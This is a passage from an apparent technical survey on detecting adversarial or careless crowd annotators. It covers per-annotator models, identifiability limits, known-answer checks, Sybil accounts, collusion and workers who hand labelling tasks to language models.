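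Zhang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *TLLC*, come closest to Stage 1, and they tested their method on real crowdsourced datasets. They found that most workers supply too few labels to train a model of each worker from scratch, so they first train a shared network on the examples whose correct label seems clear from everybody's answers. They then adapt a copy of the network to each worker's own labels and use it to fill in that worker's missing ones. This improved the combined labels.

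This makes per-annotator models feasible for people who label very little, but it loses some of the protection in Dawson and Polikar's design. Every worker's model starts from a network trained on pooled labels, so an adversary who influences the pool influences all the models. Selecting clear examples also relies on repeated labels, which are available in the setting Zhang and colleagues describe because several workers label each item. Under a strict partition, a project would have to find clear examples some other way, such as with a shared model, which brings back the risk of learning the adversary's answers.

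## How well such estimates match real annotators

Dawson and Polikar's three-stage method depends on how well a model can imitate an annotator, and they tried it only on simulated ones. The best tests with people come from research on subjective tasks, such as judging whether a post is hateful or a reply ironic. Researchers in that field want to predict individual opinions for their own sake, so their datasets record who gave each label. (Whether to filter out such disagreement at all is a separate question.)

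A model can predict labels accurately in these tests and still be useless for finding an adversary. Suppose 99 good-faith annotators get 10% of their labels wrong and one adversary gets 95% wrong. A model that ignores annotator identity and always gives the correct answer predicts 89% of all the labels, but only 5% of the adversary's. The relevant measure is how much a model improves on one that ignores identity, and few studies report it.

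### Six text datasets

Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*. They arranged each dataset as a table of texts and annotators and filled in the missing labels in three ways. Matrix factorisation gives each text and each annotator a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining the two lists reproduces the known labels. Neural collaborative filtering does the same but learns the combining rule with a neural network. The third method, a multitask network, takes the text itself as input and has a separate output for each annotator.

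The first two methods use other annotators' labels for an example, not its text, so they cannot work when each example has a single label. Only the multitask network could work under a strict partition.

Lowmanstone and colleagues hid 5% of the labels and measured how far the estimates were from the hidden labels. The table gives the root-mean-square error for five of the datasets, in steps of each dataset's rating scale. The numbers of labels per annotator are approximate averages.

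| Dataset | Steps on the scale | Labels per annotator | Matrix factorisation | Collaborative filtering | Multitask network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 2 | 4,800 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Offensive posts | 3 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Social norms | 5 | 390 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 43 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Politeness | 25 | 99 | 4.39 | 3.69 | 4.41 |

On the sentiment data, even the best method was typically off by almost one step on a five-step scale. On the hate-speech data, the error was 0.32 on a yes-or-no question, which means about 10% wrong answers if the predictions are plain yes or no, but most of those posts aren't hateful, so answering no every time might do nearly as well. We can't tell how much the models learned about individuals, because the comparison had no baseline that ignored annotator identity.

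### Why shrinkage matters for a filter

On all six datasets, the labels estimated by collaborative filtering varied less between annotators than the real labels did. The average variance per text was 7.0 lower on the politeness data and 0.31 lower on the sentiment data.

This isn't necessarily a fault in a prediction method. With only a few labels from someone, the safest guess lies somewhere between that person's record and the average for everyone. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose we could check annotator $j$'s $n_j$ labels and found a share $\bar a_j$ correct. If annotators' true accuracies have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error is

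$$\hat a_j = \mu + B_j(\bar a_j - \mu), \qquad B_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j},$$

where $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$ approximates the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The annotators of CIFAR-10N had a mean accuracy of 82% and a standard deviation of six points, which gives $\tau^2 = 0.0036$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.148$. Now add an adversary who is right 5% of the time on a task with two classes.

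| Labels from the adversary | Weight on the adversary's own record | Estimated accuracy | Label the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 67% | The correct one |
| 100 | 0.71 | 27% | The wrong one |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 8% | The wrong one |

With ten labels from the adversary, the model estimates that the adversary is right two thirds of the time, so it predicts that the adversary will label every example correctly, as a perfect annotator would. It switches to predicting the adversary's wrong labels at about 30 labels. The model would need many more to reproduce the habit of a less extreme annotator, such as someone who mislabels only open-topped 4s. The estimated probabilities would differ from a perfect annotator's sooner than the predicted labels would, so a filter should compare probabilities where possible.

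Shrinkage toward the average doesn't harm a vote as long as the average is right, because even the adversary's model then gives the correct answer. But all ten votes become the same, so agreement between annotators no longer shows who is unreliable.

Estimated labels can also make worse training data than the original labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues trained a network on the filled-in tables for three datasets and scored its predictions of the majority label by weighted F1. On the politeness data, the score fell from 0.38 with the original labels to 0.34 with multitask estimates and 0.22 with collaborative filtering. On the other two datasets, it barely changed. But a loss on disputed examples may not show up in an average. When the network predicted individual labels on the Gab posts, filling in the table made no real difference where annotators mostly agreed (0.97 either way), but lowered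 the score from about 0.72 to 0.65 where they didn't.

The only gain came from prompting ChatGPT-3.5 to predict a label from each of the 30 annotators with the fewest labels. Replacing their few real examples with 30 estimated ones raised the score from 0.31 to 0.60 on the sentiment data and from 0.49 to 0.65 on one of the two social-norms datasets. It helped slightly on three others and halved the score on the politeness data. Each score is based on 30 hidden labels and the best of several prompts, so the small differences mean little. Lowmanstone and colleagues think the gains came from having more examples rather than from anything special about the estimates.

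### Separate models or a joint one

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) contains the comparison most directly relevant to the three-stage method. It uses the same Gab posts, which 18 annotators had labelled, with about three labels per post and an average of 4,807 labels per annotator. One system had a separate copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained on each annotator's labels. This resembles the first stage of Dawson and Polikar's method, but without the unlabelled examples. A multitask system used one copy of BERT for all the annotators, with a separate output layer for each.

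| System | F1 on individual labels | F1 on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each annotator | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| Multitask network | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| One model trained on majority votes | Not measured | 57.3 |

Training a separate model for each annotator worked less well than training a joint model, even with thousands of labels per person, and the separate models' combined vote did worse than a single model that ignored identity. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute this to the annotators who had labelled relatively little. Semi-supervised training might close some of the gap, but they did not test this. The separate models also took seven times as long to train.

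The multitask network's score is modest in absolute terms. When it predicted that a given person would call a post hateful, it was right 64% of the time, and it found 63% of the posts that the person did call hateful. A filter that flagged every mismatch would very often flag these annotators' genuine labels.

Rare classes make the shortage of labels worse. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts labelled for emotions, 82 annotators gave an average of 2,371 labels each, but six gave fewer than 100. The annotators marked an average of 1.6% of posts as fear, so a person with 100 labels supplies one or two examples of it. On the full data, the multitask network did better than ordinary training on two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, although the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

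*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) studied a less subjective task, grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It modelled individual doctors who had graded the photographs, then learned how much weight to give each modelled doctor. This improved diagnosis, but that improvement, like the majority-label scores above, doesn't show that each model matched its doctor.

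### Learning from other annotators' habits

A joint model can use what annotators have in common without treating them as identical. *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) represents each annotator by a query, a list of numbers that determines which parts of an image or video the network attends to. The queries interact, so the model's estimate for an annotator with few labels can draw on annotators with similar habits. Each annotator then has a separate classifier.

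The researchers collected two datasets with unusually many labels per person. In STREET, ten people rated 4,300 city photographs on five qualities, such as safety and liveliness. In AMER, 13 people named the emotion in video clips, choosing from eight options. Ten of them labelled about 1,000 clips each, and the other three labelled almost all 5,207. QuMAB correctly predicted 84% of individual labels on AMER, compared with 78% to 80% for three earlier methods that also model annotators. On STREET, it correctly predicted 58% to 64%, depending on which of the five qualities was rated.

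Replacing the separate classifiers with a single shared one lowered accuracy to 61% on AMER and to between 49% and 56% on STREET. This suggests that knowing the annotator helps considerably. However, the single-classifier version isn't a fully identity-blind baseline, because it seems to keep the annotators' queries.

More labels did not always mean better predictions. QuMAB was right 92% to 95% of the time for the ten people with about 1,000 labels and 40% to 61% of the time for the three with over 5,000. Those three labelled nearly every clip while the others labelled about a fifth, so the clips may explain the difference in accuracy. Removing labels at random tests the effect of quantity more fairly, and average accuracy on AMER fell from 84% to 66% when 40% were removed.

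Zhang and colleagues also tested the most important step in the three-stage method, filling in missing labels before a vote. They hid 40% of the test labels on AMER, and a majority vote of the rest matched the full panel's vote on 81% of clips. Filling the gaps with QuMAB's estimates first raised this to 88%. On STREET, agreement rose from 89–92% to 93–95%. This is the best evidence here that estimates of real people's labels can improve a vote. But most of the labels in these votes were still real, whereas nine out of ten are estimates in the running example. The researchers had also already screened AMER for careless annotators, the kind a filter is meant to find.

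### Predictions from language models

A language model can imitate an annotator from examples in its prompt, without separate training for each person. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested this alongside other approaches, in which teams predicted what a named annotator would answer on four datasets. Sorensen and Choi (2025) won overall with the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, which uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They first trained it on more than 40 other datasets with varied human answers, then on the competition's own data. Each prompt contained the annotator's age, gender and similar details, as many of their past labels as fit, and the new item.

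Sorensen and Choi also ran the system with only one past label in the prompt. This version is the closest to an identity-blind one, although the prompt still included the personal details. The table shows errors, so lower is better. For irony and inference (whether one sentence follows from another), the error is the share of wrong answers. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale.

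| Task | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Always the most common answer | Winner, one past label | Winner, full prompt | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 31.6% | 30.5% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 23.9% | 18.5% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 400 | 36.2% | 21.6% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Inference | 4 | 361 | 34.5% | 32.1% | 27.0% | 12.4% |

The best accuracy on irony was 71.1%, compared with 69.5% for the version given almost no information about the annotator and 68.4% for a constant answer. No other team did significantly better than the constant answer, including the overall runner-up, which gave a language model ten examples from each annotator (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Because the gain is so small, a mismatch between the predicted and the given label is weak evidence that the label is corrupted.

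The largest improvement over always giving the same answer was on inference, where a BERT-based system reached 87.6% accuracy compared with 65.5%. The conditions were favourable because the four annotators had labelled almost everything and the system could use the explanations they wrote for each label, which an ordinary labelling project doesn't collect. The test covered only 50 items.

Past labels helped much more than personal details. Removing the details raised the winner's error on irony from 28.9% to 29.5% and made no difference on sarcasm. Without training on the task, the winner's error on irony was 31.6%, the same as for a constant answer. Larger models did better in some comparisons without this training, so newer ones may improve on these figures.

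### Unusual annotators and the number of labels needed

A filter needs accurate models of the annotators who differ from everyone else, but these seem to be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English text datasets. They left out prompted language models, which had cost too much in preliminary tests and brought no improvement. For each annotator, they measured how often other people labeled the same texts differently, and related this to the algorithms' squared error, scaled to a maximum of 1. Error was 0.025 higher for each standard deviation of added disagreement, which for yes-or-no predictions means 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred.

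Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but so would carelessness, because no model can predict random answers. An adversary who follows a consistent rule could be much easier to predict than a careless person. The study doesn't separate these cases. It does show that annotator identity can be of little use in practice. On some datasets, the best algorithm averaged other people's ratings of the same text, which requires several labels per text.

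The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference to the error, but this may reflect the data more than the algorithms. In 20 of the 46 datasets, annotators averaged fewer than five labels each, too few for any model to learn much about a person. Those datasets counted for less because the analysis gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, but the result still can't show that a thousand labels are no better than ten.

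No study here identifies a minimum number of labels per annotator. Language models benefited from records of about 30 to 120 labels per person, though the gain on irony was tiny. The joint networks that predicted individuals reasonably well mostly had 1,000 or more labels per person, and QuMAB lost much of its accuracy when that fell to about 600. Separate models did not match a joint network even with an average of 4,800 labels each. The 1,000 labels per annotator in the running example are therefore at the low end of what has worked with human annotators. In nearly all of these datasets, several people had also labelled the same items.

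## What cannot be learned when annotators overlap little

Annotators are easy to compare when they label the same examples, but in a strict partition no two annotators do. Two other problems often accompany this lack of overlap, and they have different effects. Annotators may have labelled different kinds of input, or each may have labelled too few examples to be judged.

| Shortage | Example | What it rules out | Would more labels of the same kind help? |
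|---|---|---|---|
| No shared examples | Each image goes to one annotator, chosen at random | Methods that compare labels on the same example | No, but other methods work |
| Different inputs | One annotator gets all the scrawled digits | A fair comparison of that annotator with the rest | No |
| Too few labels per annotator | A thousand annotators label ten images each | Reliable verdicts on individuals | Yes |

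A project can have any of these problems without the others. If one radiologist labels 50,000 knee scans and another labels 50,000 lung scans, there are plenty of labels from each but no scans in common on which to compare them. A thousand people who rate the same ten comments overlap completely, but ten ratings reveal little about any one person. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that recruiting more people doesn't make up for too few labels per person.

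### Doing without shared examples

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For methods that ignore the inputs, such as Dawid and Skene's, the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues gives conditions under which the annotators' confusion matrices are identifiable. They are identifiable if three annotators label enough of the same examples and none of their matrices is singular, as the matrix of someone who answers at random would be. Examples shared by only two annotators at a time can also be enough if the annotators include an expert for every class. Using pairs takes less data, because with ten classes there are 100 combinations of two answers and 1,000 of three. Neither condition holds when the examples are strictly partitioned among the annotators.

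Methods that compare annotators through a shared model don't need shared examples, provided that random assignment gives everyone the same kinds of input. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, give a guarantee for those that, like Tanno and colleagues', combine a classifier $p(x)$ with a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$ for each annotator. As before, the labels alone don't settle who is to blame for an error, because only the product of the two affects them, and

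$$p(x)\,C^{(j)} = \big(p(x)\,Q\big)\big(Q^{-1}C^{(j)}\big)$$

for every invertible matrix $Q$. If $Q$ swaps 4s and 9s, for example, the right-hand side describes a classifier that confuses the two digits and annotators who all swap them back.

Their theorem rules out such alternatives, except for a renaming of the classes, under two main conditions. Each class needs a specialist. For the digit 4, this is someone who gives the label 4 to nearly all 4s and to almost nothing else. Different digits can have different specialists. Each class also needs at least one example that almost certainly belongs to it. Annotators don't have to err independently, and no condition sets a minimum number of labels per example. But the theorem assumes that annotators are assigned to examples at random.

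In one experiment, five weak classifiers, each trained on 100 to 500 images, acted as the annotators. Each classifier labelled each image with probability 0.1, so about 80% of the labelled images had only one label. The table shows test accuracy with 5,000 images for handwritten digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then ordinary training | 83.4% | 62.0% |
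| Khetan and colleagues' method | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Tanno and colleagues' method | 63.7% | 69.8% |
| One matrix per annotator, no extra term | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| One matrix per annotator, with a term that favours varied predictions | 85.9% | 80.6% |

The extra term in the last row makes up for the lack of specialists among these annotators. It gave a large gain on clothing, but on digits its lead over majority vote was within the variation between runs. Three of the four methods that used annotators' identities did worse on digits than majority vote, which ignores identity. Random assignment makes it possible to learn from little more than one label per example, but a method can still fail to do so.

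All of this assumes that an annotator's error rates depend only on the correct class. If they can vary freely from one example to the next, the problem becomes much harder. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that methods then need $2K-1$ labels per example for $K$ classes, or 19 for digits, unless they make further assumptions. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a compromise called COINNet, which gives each annotator a fixed matrix of error rates but allows occasional exceptions. Two annotators can then be enough to identify the correct classifier. COINNet reached 93.7% accuracy on ImageNet-15N, a set of images with human labels, compared with 81.1% for the next best method.

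### A medical annotator and a legal one

Suppose annotators are asked to mark texts that express dissatisfaction. Annotator A labels 1,000 medical texts and annotator B labels 1,000 legal ones. In medicine a complaint is often a symptom, as in "a complaint of chest pain", and A labels such texts "no". In law a complaint can be the document that opens a lawsuit, and B labels those texts "yes". If a model learns from A's labels to answer "no" whenever the word "complaint" appears, it will contradict B's label on every legal text about such a complaint.

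One explanation is that B is corrupt and the correct answer is "no". The other is that legal texts follow a different rule and B is right. Both predict the same 2,000 labels, so a filter that has only the texts, the labels and the annotators' names can't distinguish between them. Most readers will side with B because they know from outside the data what a complaint is in law.

Let $r_j(x)$ be annotator $j$'s labelling rule, the probabilities with which $j$ would give each label to input $x$, and let $R_j$ be the region of inputs that $j$ labelled. We can learn $r_j(x)$ from these labels only for $x$ in $R_j$, however many we collect. Estimates for other inputs depend on how the model extrapolates, and two models that fit A's medical labels equally well can predict different labels for every legal text.

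Semi-supervised training doesn't solve this. A model can learn from unlabelled legal texts which ones are similar, but not how A would have labelled them. The three-stage method therefore relies on random assignment, which gives all annotators the same region.

Bayes' rule shows how little the labels can contribute. Write $L$ for all the labels, $H_1$ for "B is corrupt" and $H_2$ for "legal texts follow another rule". Then

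$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid L)}{P(H_2 \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid H_1)}{P(L \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Both explanations predict the same labels, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If we considered corruption a tenth as likely as a different rule before seeing any labels, we should still consider it a tenth as likely after seeing 2,000 labels or two million. A filter that chooses between the two explanations must therefore rely on a prior assumption, often one implicit in the choice of model.

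### Two opposite mistakes

A filter that scores annotators by their agreement with a shared model can discard a good annotator who labels different texts from everyone else. Suppose nine annotators label medical texts and a tenth, a careful specialist, labels 1,000 legal ones. There are two classes, and all ten annotators get 10% of their labels wrong. A simple shared model that has learned mostly from the medical texts classifies 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the legal ones. If errors are independent, the model agrees with a medical annotator on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of texts and with the specialist on only $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$. A medical annotator who got 30% of labels wrong would agree with the model on 66%, so the filter would discard the specialist first.

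Voting on estimated labels can do similar harm. Suppose the nine medical annotators' models all label the same 60% of the legal texts correctly and make the same mistakes on the rest. Their predictions outvote the specialist's label nine to one wherever the two differ, so the number of wrong labels on the legal texts rises from 100 to 400.

A more flexible shared model makes the opposite mistake. Its only labels for legal texts come from the tenth annotator, so if that annotator has reversed every answer, the model learns the reversed rule. Its predictions then match the tenth annotator's labels about as often as anyone else's. The corrupt labels pass the filter, and the final classifier gets most legal texts wrong. If legal texts make up a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy may fall only from 90% to 82%, which is easy to overlook.

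If an honest specialist and a corrupt one would produce the same data, a filter must either keep both specialists' labels or remove both. Adjusting the threshold only changes whether the filter wrongly keeps the corrupt specialist's labels or wrongly removes the honest one's.

### Adversaries among annotators with different data

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) proves a related impossibility result in which even a second annotator in the same region doesn't help. Each of $n$ users supplies examples from a distribution that may differ from everyone else's. Honest users all label their examples by the same correct rule. The proof needs only two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Users 1 and 2 see only $x_1$, which user 1 labels 1 and user 2 labels 0. Everyone else sees only $x_0$ and labels it 0.

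One of the two annotators is lying, but the data are the same whichever one it is. A learner that must give everyone the same classifier therefore fails at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with infinitely many examples. A single adversary is enough to cause this, however many honest annotators there are, because the others never see $x_1$. An honest majority across the whole project doesn't help unless honest annotators are also the majority in each region.

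Qiao avoids the impossibility by giving each user a separate classifier. User 1's classifier labels $x_1$ as 1 and user 2's labels it as 0, so whichever user is honest has a correct classifier. Users can still save work by pooling data. The algorithm looks for a classifier that perfectly fits the data of at least 90% of the users, tests it on fresh examples from each user, and gives it to the users for whom it works. It then repeats this with the remaining users. Once adversaries could make up more than 10% of them, it trains a separate classifier for each user who is left.

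If at most a fraction $\eta$ of users are adversaries and $n$ isn't too large compared with the complexity of the classifiers, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\eta n + \ln n$$

times the number for one user. With 100 users and at most ten adversaries this comes to about 15, leaving out constants, while separate learning for everyone would cost 100. Qiao also proves that the term $\eta n$ is unavoidable. Only one honest user might have informative data, and every adversary can imitate that user with a different made-up rule, so the learner has to study each of them at full length.

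Searching through groups of users takes exponential time, and Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can do much better than learning separately when the number of adversaries grows with the number of users. A more basic obstacle for a labelling project is that it usually needs one cleaned dataset and one classifier, which Qiao proves impossible.

### Annotators assigned by topic

These are worst cases, and in practice different topics often have much in common. Dekel and Shamir tested this with the Reuters articles by creating 99 annotators, one for each narrow topic. Each annotator labelled all the articles on its topic, except that an article with several topics went to one of the relevant annotators at random. They then flipped all the labels from between 5 and 40 of the annotators and ran the version of their algorithm that learns from one example at a time.

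On five of the six classification problems, the algorithm beat the standard machine in most runs. At low to moderate noise, its excess error was often 40% of the standard machine's or less. On the sixth problem, which separated corporate from economic news, it did slightly worse at very low noise and no worse at higher levels. Once more than 35% of the labels were wrong, it had no visible advantage on any problem. The share of wrong labels varied widely between runs because topics differ in size, and five malicious annotators could control a large part of the data.

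The method probably worked because topics share vocabulary. A linear classifier trained on many economic topics can predict the correct labels for another one fairly well, which makes reversed labels detectable. The experiment included no honest annotator working on a topic with a different correct rule, so it didn't test the harder half of the thought experiment. It shows that extrapolation can catch a corrupt specialist, but not how often it would discard a careful one.

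### Random assignment and shared items

The most direct remedy is to assign examples at random, but this can mean giving people work they do badly. Suppose A and B each mislabel 10% of examples in their own field and 25% in the other. If the fields are equally large, assigning every example at random raises the error rate from 10% to 17.5%. If only a tenth of each person's work comes from the other field, the error rate rises to 11.5%, and 100 of each person's 1,000 labels can still be compared with the other person's. With only two annotators, though, we may find that they disagree without being able to tell who is right, as in Qiao's proof.

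A project with several lawyers can assign the legal texts at random among them, so every text still goes to an expert. But dividing annotators by field makes each field easier for adversaries to control. If 30 annotators work in ten fields of three people each, two colluding adversaries can form a majority in one field while making up only 7% of the workforce.

Another option is to give every annotator the same small set of common items. If the ten annotators of the running example each label 50 common images and 950 others, the project covers 9,550 images instead of 10,000. With 100 common images, it covers 9,100. Common items allow a direct comparison of any two annotators, but only on the kinds of input in the set. Checking B's legal work, for example, requires common items that include legal texts.

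In a large crowd, not every pair of annotators needs to share items. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for two classes. It assumes that good annotators have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and bad ones at least $4\varepsilon$, so two good annotators disagree on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least $3\varepsilon$. The method compares randomly chosen pairs and links two annotators if they disagree on less than $2.5\varepsilon$ of their shared items. It then tests whether annotators outside the large groups of linked annotators belong to one of them.

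If more than half of the annotators are good, the largest linked group will, with high probability, contain all the good annotators and no others. For 100 annotators, the first round tests about 1,100 of the 4,950 pairs. The number of labels each person must give grows like $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln n$, so adding annotators increases each person's work only slightly. The method needs a wide gap between good and bad annotators. If good annotators are wrong 10% of the time, the guarantee covers only bad annotators who are wrong at least 40% of the time.

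### Questions with known answers

Comparing annotators on shared items still requires an honest majority. The project can avoid this requirement by asking questions with known answers and checking each annotator's responses against them. Such questions can also settle the case of A and B, if a trusted lawyer supplies the correct labels for some legal texts.

The number of such questions needed depends on how much the annotators' error rates differ. In the running example, where adversaries are wrong 95% of the time, asking five questions and allowing up to two errors would misjudge fewer than 1% of the adversaries and fewer than 1% of the good-faith annotators. Distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 30% takes many more questions. The next table gives exact binomial probabilities, with the error limit chosen to keep both kinds of mistake low. The last column is for a group of seven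 good annotators and three bad ones.

| Known-answer items | Reject at | Good annotators rejected | Bad annotators kept | All ten judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 errors | 13.3% | 10.7% | 26% |
| 50 | 10 errors | 2.5% | 4.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 19 errors | 0.5% | 0.5% | 96% |

Twenty questions are enough for a rough screening, but a project should have at least 50 before discarding all of an annotator's work. One hundred questions would make up 10% of the work for an annotator who labels 1,000 images, and 18% for the average ImageNet worker.

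The numbers also apply to each region separately. If open-topped 4s make up 2% of the images, a random set of 100 questions contains about two of them, which is too few to identify an annotator who mislabels only those.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study such questions for preference data, where people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Many of these choices have no clearly correct label. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions with near-certain answers, in the same format as the normal work and from the same distribution. They find candidates with a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, by picking the pairs for which its predictions are most certain. On most of six datasets, the predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human labels more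 than 90% of the time.

Some of the answers will still be doubtful, which is why they suggest having experts check the selection. If 5% of the supposedly known answers were wrong, an annotator with a true error rate of 10% would appear to fail 14% of the questions, and one with a rate of 30% would appear to fail 32%. The gap between the two shrinks only slightly, but an error limit that assumes the known answers are all correct would reject more good annotators. The two requirements also conflict somewhat, because questions with near-certain answers are probably easier than average. Such questions test attention better than they test judgement on difficult cases.

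In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared realistic check questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they compared people who got every check right with people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary questions when the checks were realistic, so realistic checks were better at identifying who was doing good work. Annotators can recognise an explicit instruction and answer only that question carefully.

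Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who earns a bonus for passing and reduces their effort as soon as passing becomes nearly certain. Adding questions then helps less than the table suggests. For an annotator with a fixed error rate, going from 20 to 100 questions cuts wrongful rejections by a factor of almost 30. In their model, the variance of the test result shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ questions, or by a factor of 2.8 over the same range.

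A project that has already collected its labels can do much the same by drawing 50 of B's legal texts at random and having a trusted lawyer label them again. The random sample represents the legal texts B labeled, and B can't have treated those 50 differently because they were chosen only after B had labeled them. This method needs 50 expert labels for each annotator, whereas a common set of questions needs expert answers only once.

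### How little repetition can be enough

If a project can choose whom to ask as it goes along, it may not need to judge individual annotators. Awasthi and colleagues consider a large crowd in which, say, 70% of annotators are always right and the rest answer in any way they like. With a majority vote on every example, making all 10,000 labels correct with 95% probability would take about 150 votes per example, according to a standard bound. They prove that a constant average number of labels per example is enough, however large the dataset, and that each person needs to label only one example.

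Their method saves labels by repeating them mainly where a classifier is likely to be wrong.

1. Collect many votes on a small set of examples and train a rough classifier on the results.
2. Go through a much larger set, asking one random annotator at a time about each example. Stop as soon as a majority of the answers agrees with the classifier. Examples on which this doesn't happen within a fixed number of answers are probably the classifier's mistakes.
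3. Collect many votes on those examples and on a small random sample, and train a second classifier on a set in which the first one is wrong half the time.
4. Train a third classifier on examples where the first two disagree, again with many votes on each, and let the three vote.

Step 2 is cheap because the rough classifier is usually right. Let $N$ be the expected number of answers before the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones. With probability 0.7 the first answer is correct and the questioning stops. Otherwise the correct answers have to make up two places, which takes $2N$ more on average. So

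$$N = 1 + 0.3 \times 2N = 2.5.$$

The vote in step 4 combines three mediocre classifiers into a more accurate one. If each has an error rate of $p$ on the kind of examples it was trained for, the combined error rate is at most $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is 2.8% for $p = 10\%$.

When fewer than half of the annotators are perfect, an expert has to label occasional examples. The expert labels an example on which the annotators are split, and the method from then on uses only the annotators who got it right. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the annotators is perfect, the expert needs to label at most $2/\alpha$ examples, or 20 when only one annotator in ten is perfect. Each annotator then labels on the order of $1/\alpha$ examples.

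These results apply to two classes, and they require good annotators who never make mistakes and whom the project can ask about any example. If the good annotators sometimes make mistakes, they may all follow the same slightly wrong rule, and no number of their votes would reveal it. The results also don't cover specialists who can label only one field, because randomly chosen annotators must be able to check one another's answers.

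## Adversaries who use several accounts or corrupt only some labels

A record of who labelled what identifies only accounts. The methods described so far assume that each account belongs to one person who works alone and keeps the same habits throughout. Adversaries can exploit any case where this assumption fails, and well-meaning annotators sometimes create such cases too.

### When an account isn't a person

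If seven honest people label with one account each and an adversary opens eight accounts, only seven of the fifteen accounts are honest. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues and a vote among per-annotator models both need an honest majority of accounts, so both fail. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a version in which all of one person's accounts submit the same random answers, making careful independent workers look like the outliers. The usual defence is to search for clusters of accounts that agree suspiciously often. This doesn't work in a strict partition, where no two accounts label the same example. There, the adversary's accounts would have to follow a common rule, such as labelling 4s as 9s, and only a model of each account could reveal it.

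Several people who collude can produce exactly the same data as one person with several accounts. Identity checks won't catch them, because each account does belong to a different person. Collusion violates the assumption that annotators err independently, which even a plain majority vote makes, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. Dawid and Skene's method treats every label as separate evidence. If it estimates that three annotators are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, three matching answers multiply the odds in favor of that answer by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If the three agreed on the answer beforehand, they have given only one opinion, and the factor should be at most 9.

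Several people can also share one account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which owners of American and European accounts for AI training hire someone in another country to do the work, then split the wage. This breaks the assumption that an account has one stable set of habits. If a careful person labels half of an account's 1,000 images with 5% errors and a careless person labels the rest with 45%, the account's error rate is 25%. Removing the whole account would discard the careful person's 475 correct labels along with the careless person's 225 wrong ones. Scoring each week's labels separately might reveal a change of worker, but known-answer questions asked only when the account opens would miss it.

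### Annotators who ask the same language model

Annotators who have never met can give matching wrong answers if they all pass their work to the same language model. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. According to an internal document, reviewers should judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, and should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable.

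Nobody knows how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. The survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing had noticed workers using language models, though this doesn't measure the share of workers who do so. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants admitted using them. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign and 14 mentioned similar answers from different workers. The paper concludes that reliable detection isn't yet feasible for free text. Detection should be even harder for labels, because a "yes" or a "9" has no writing style.

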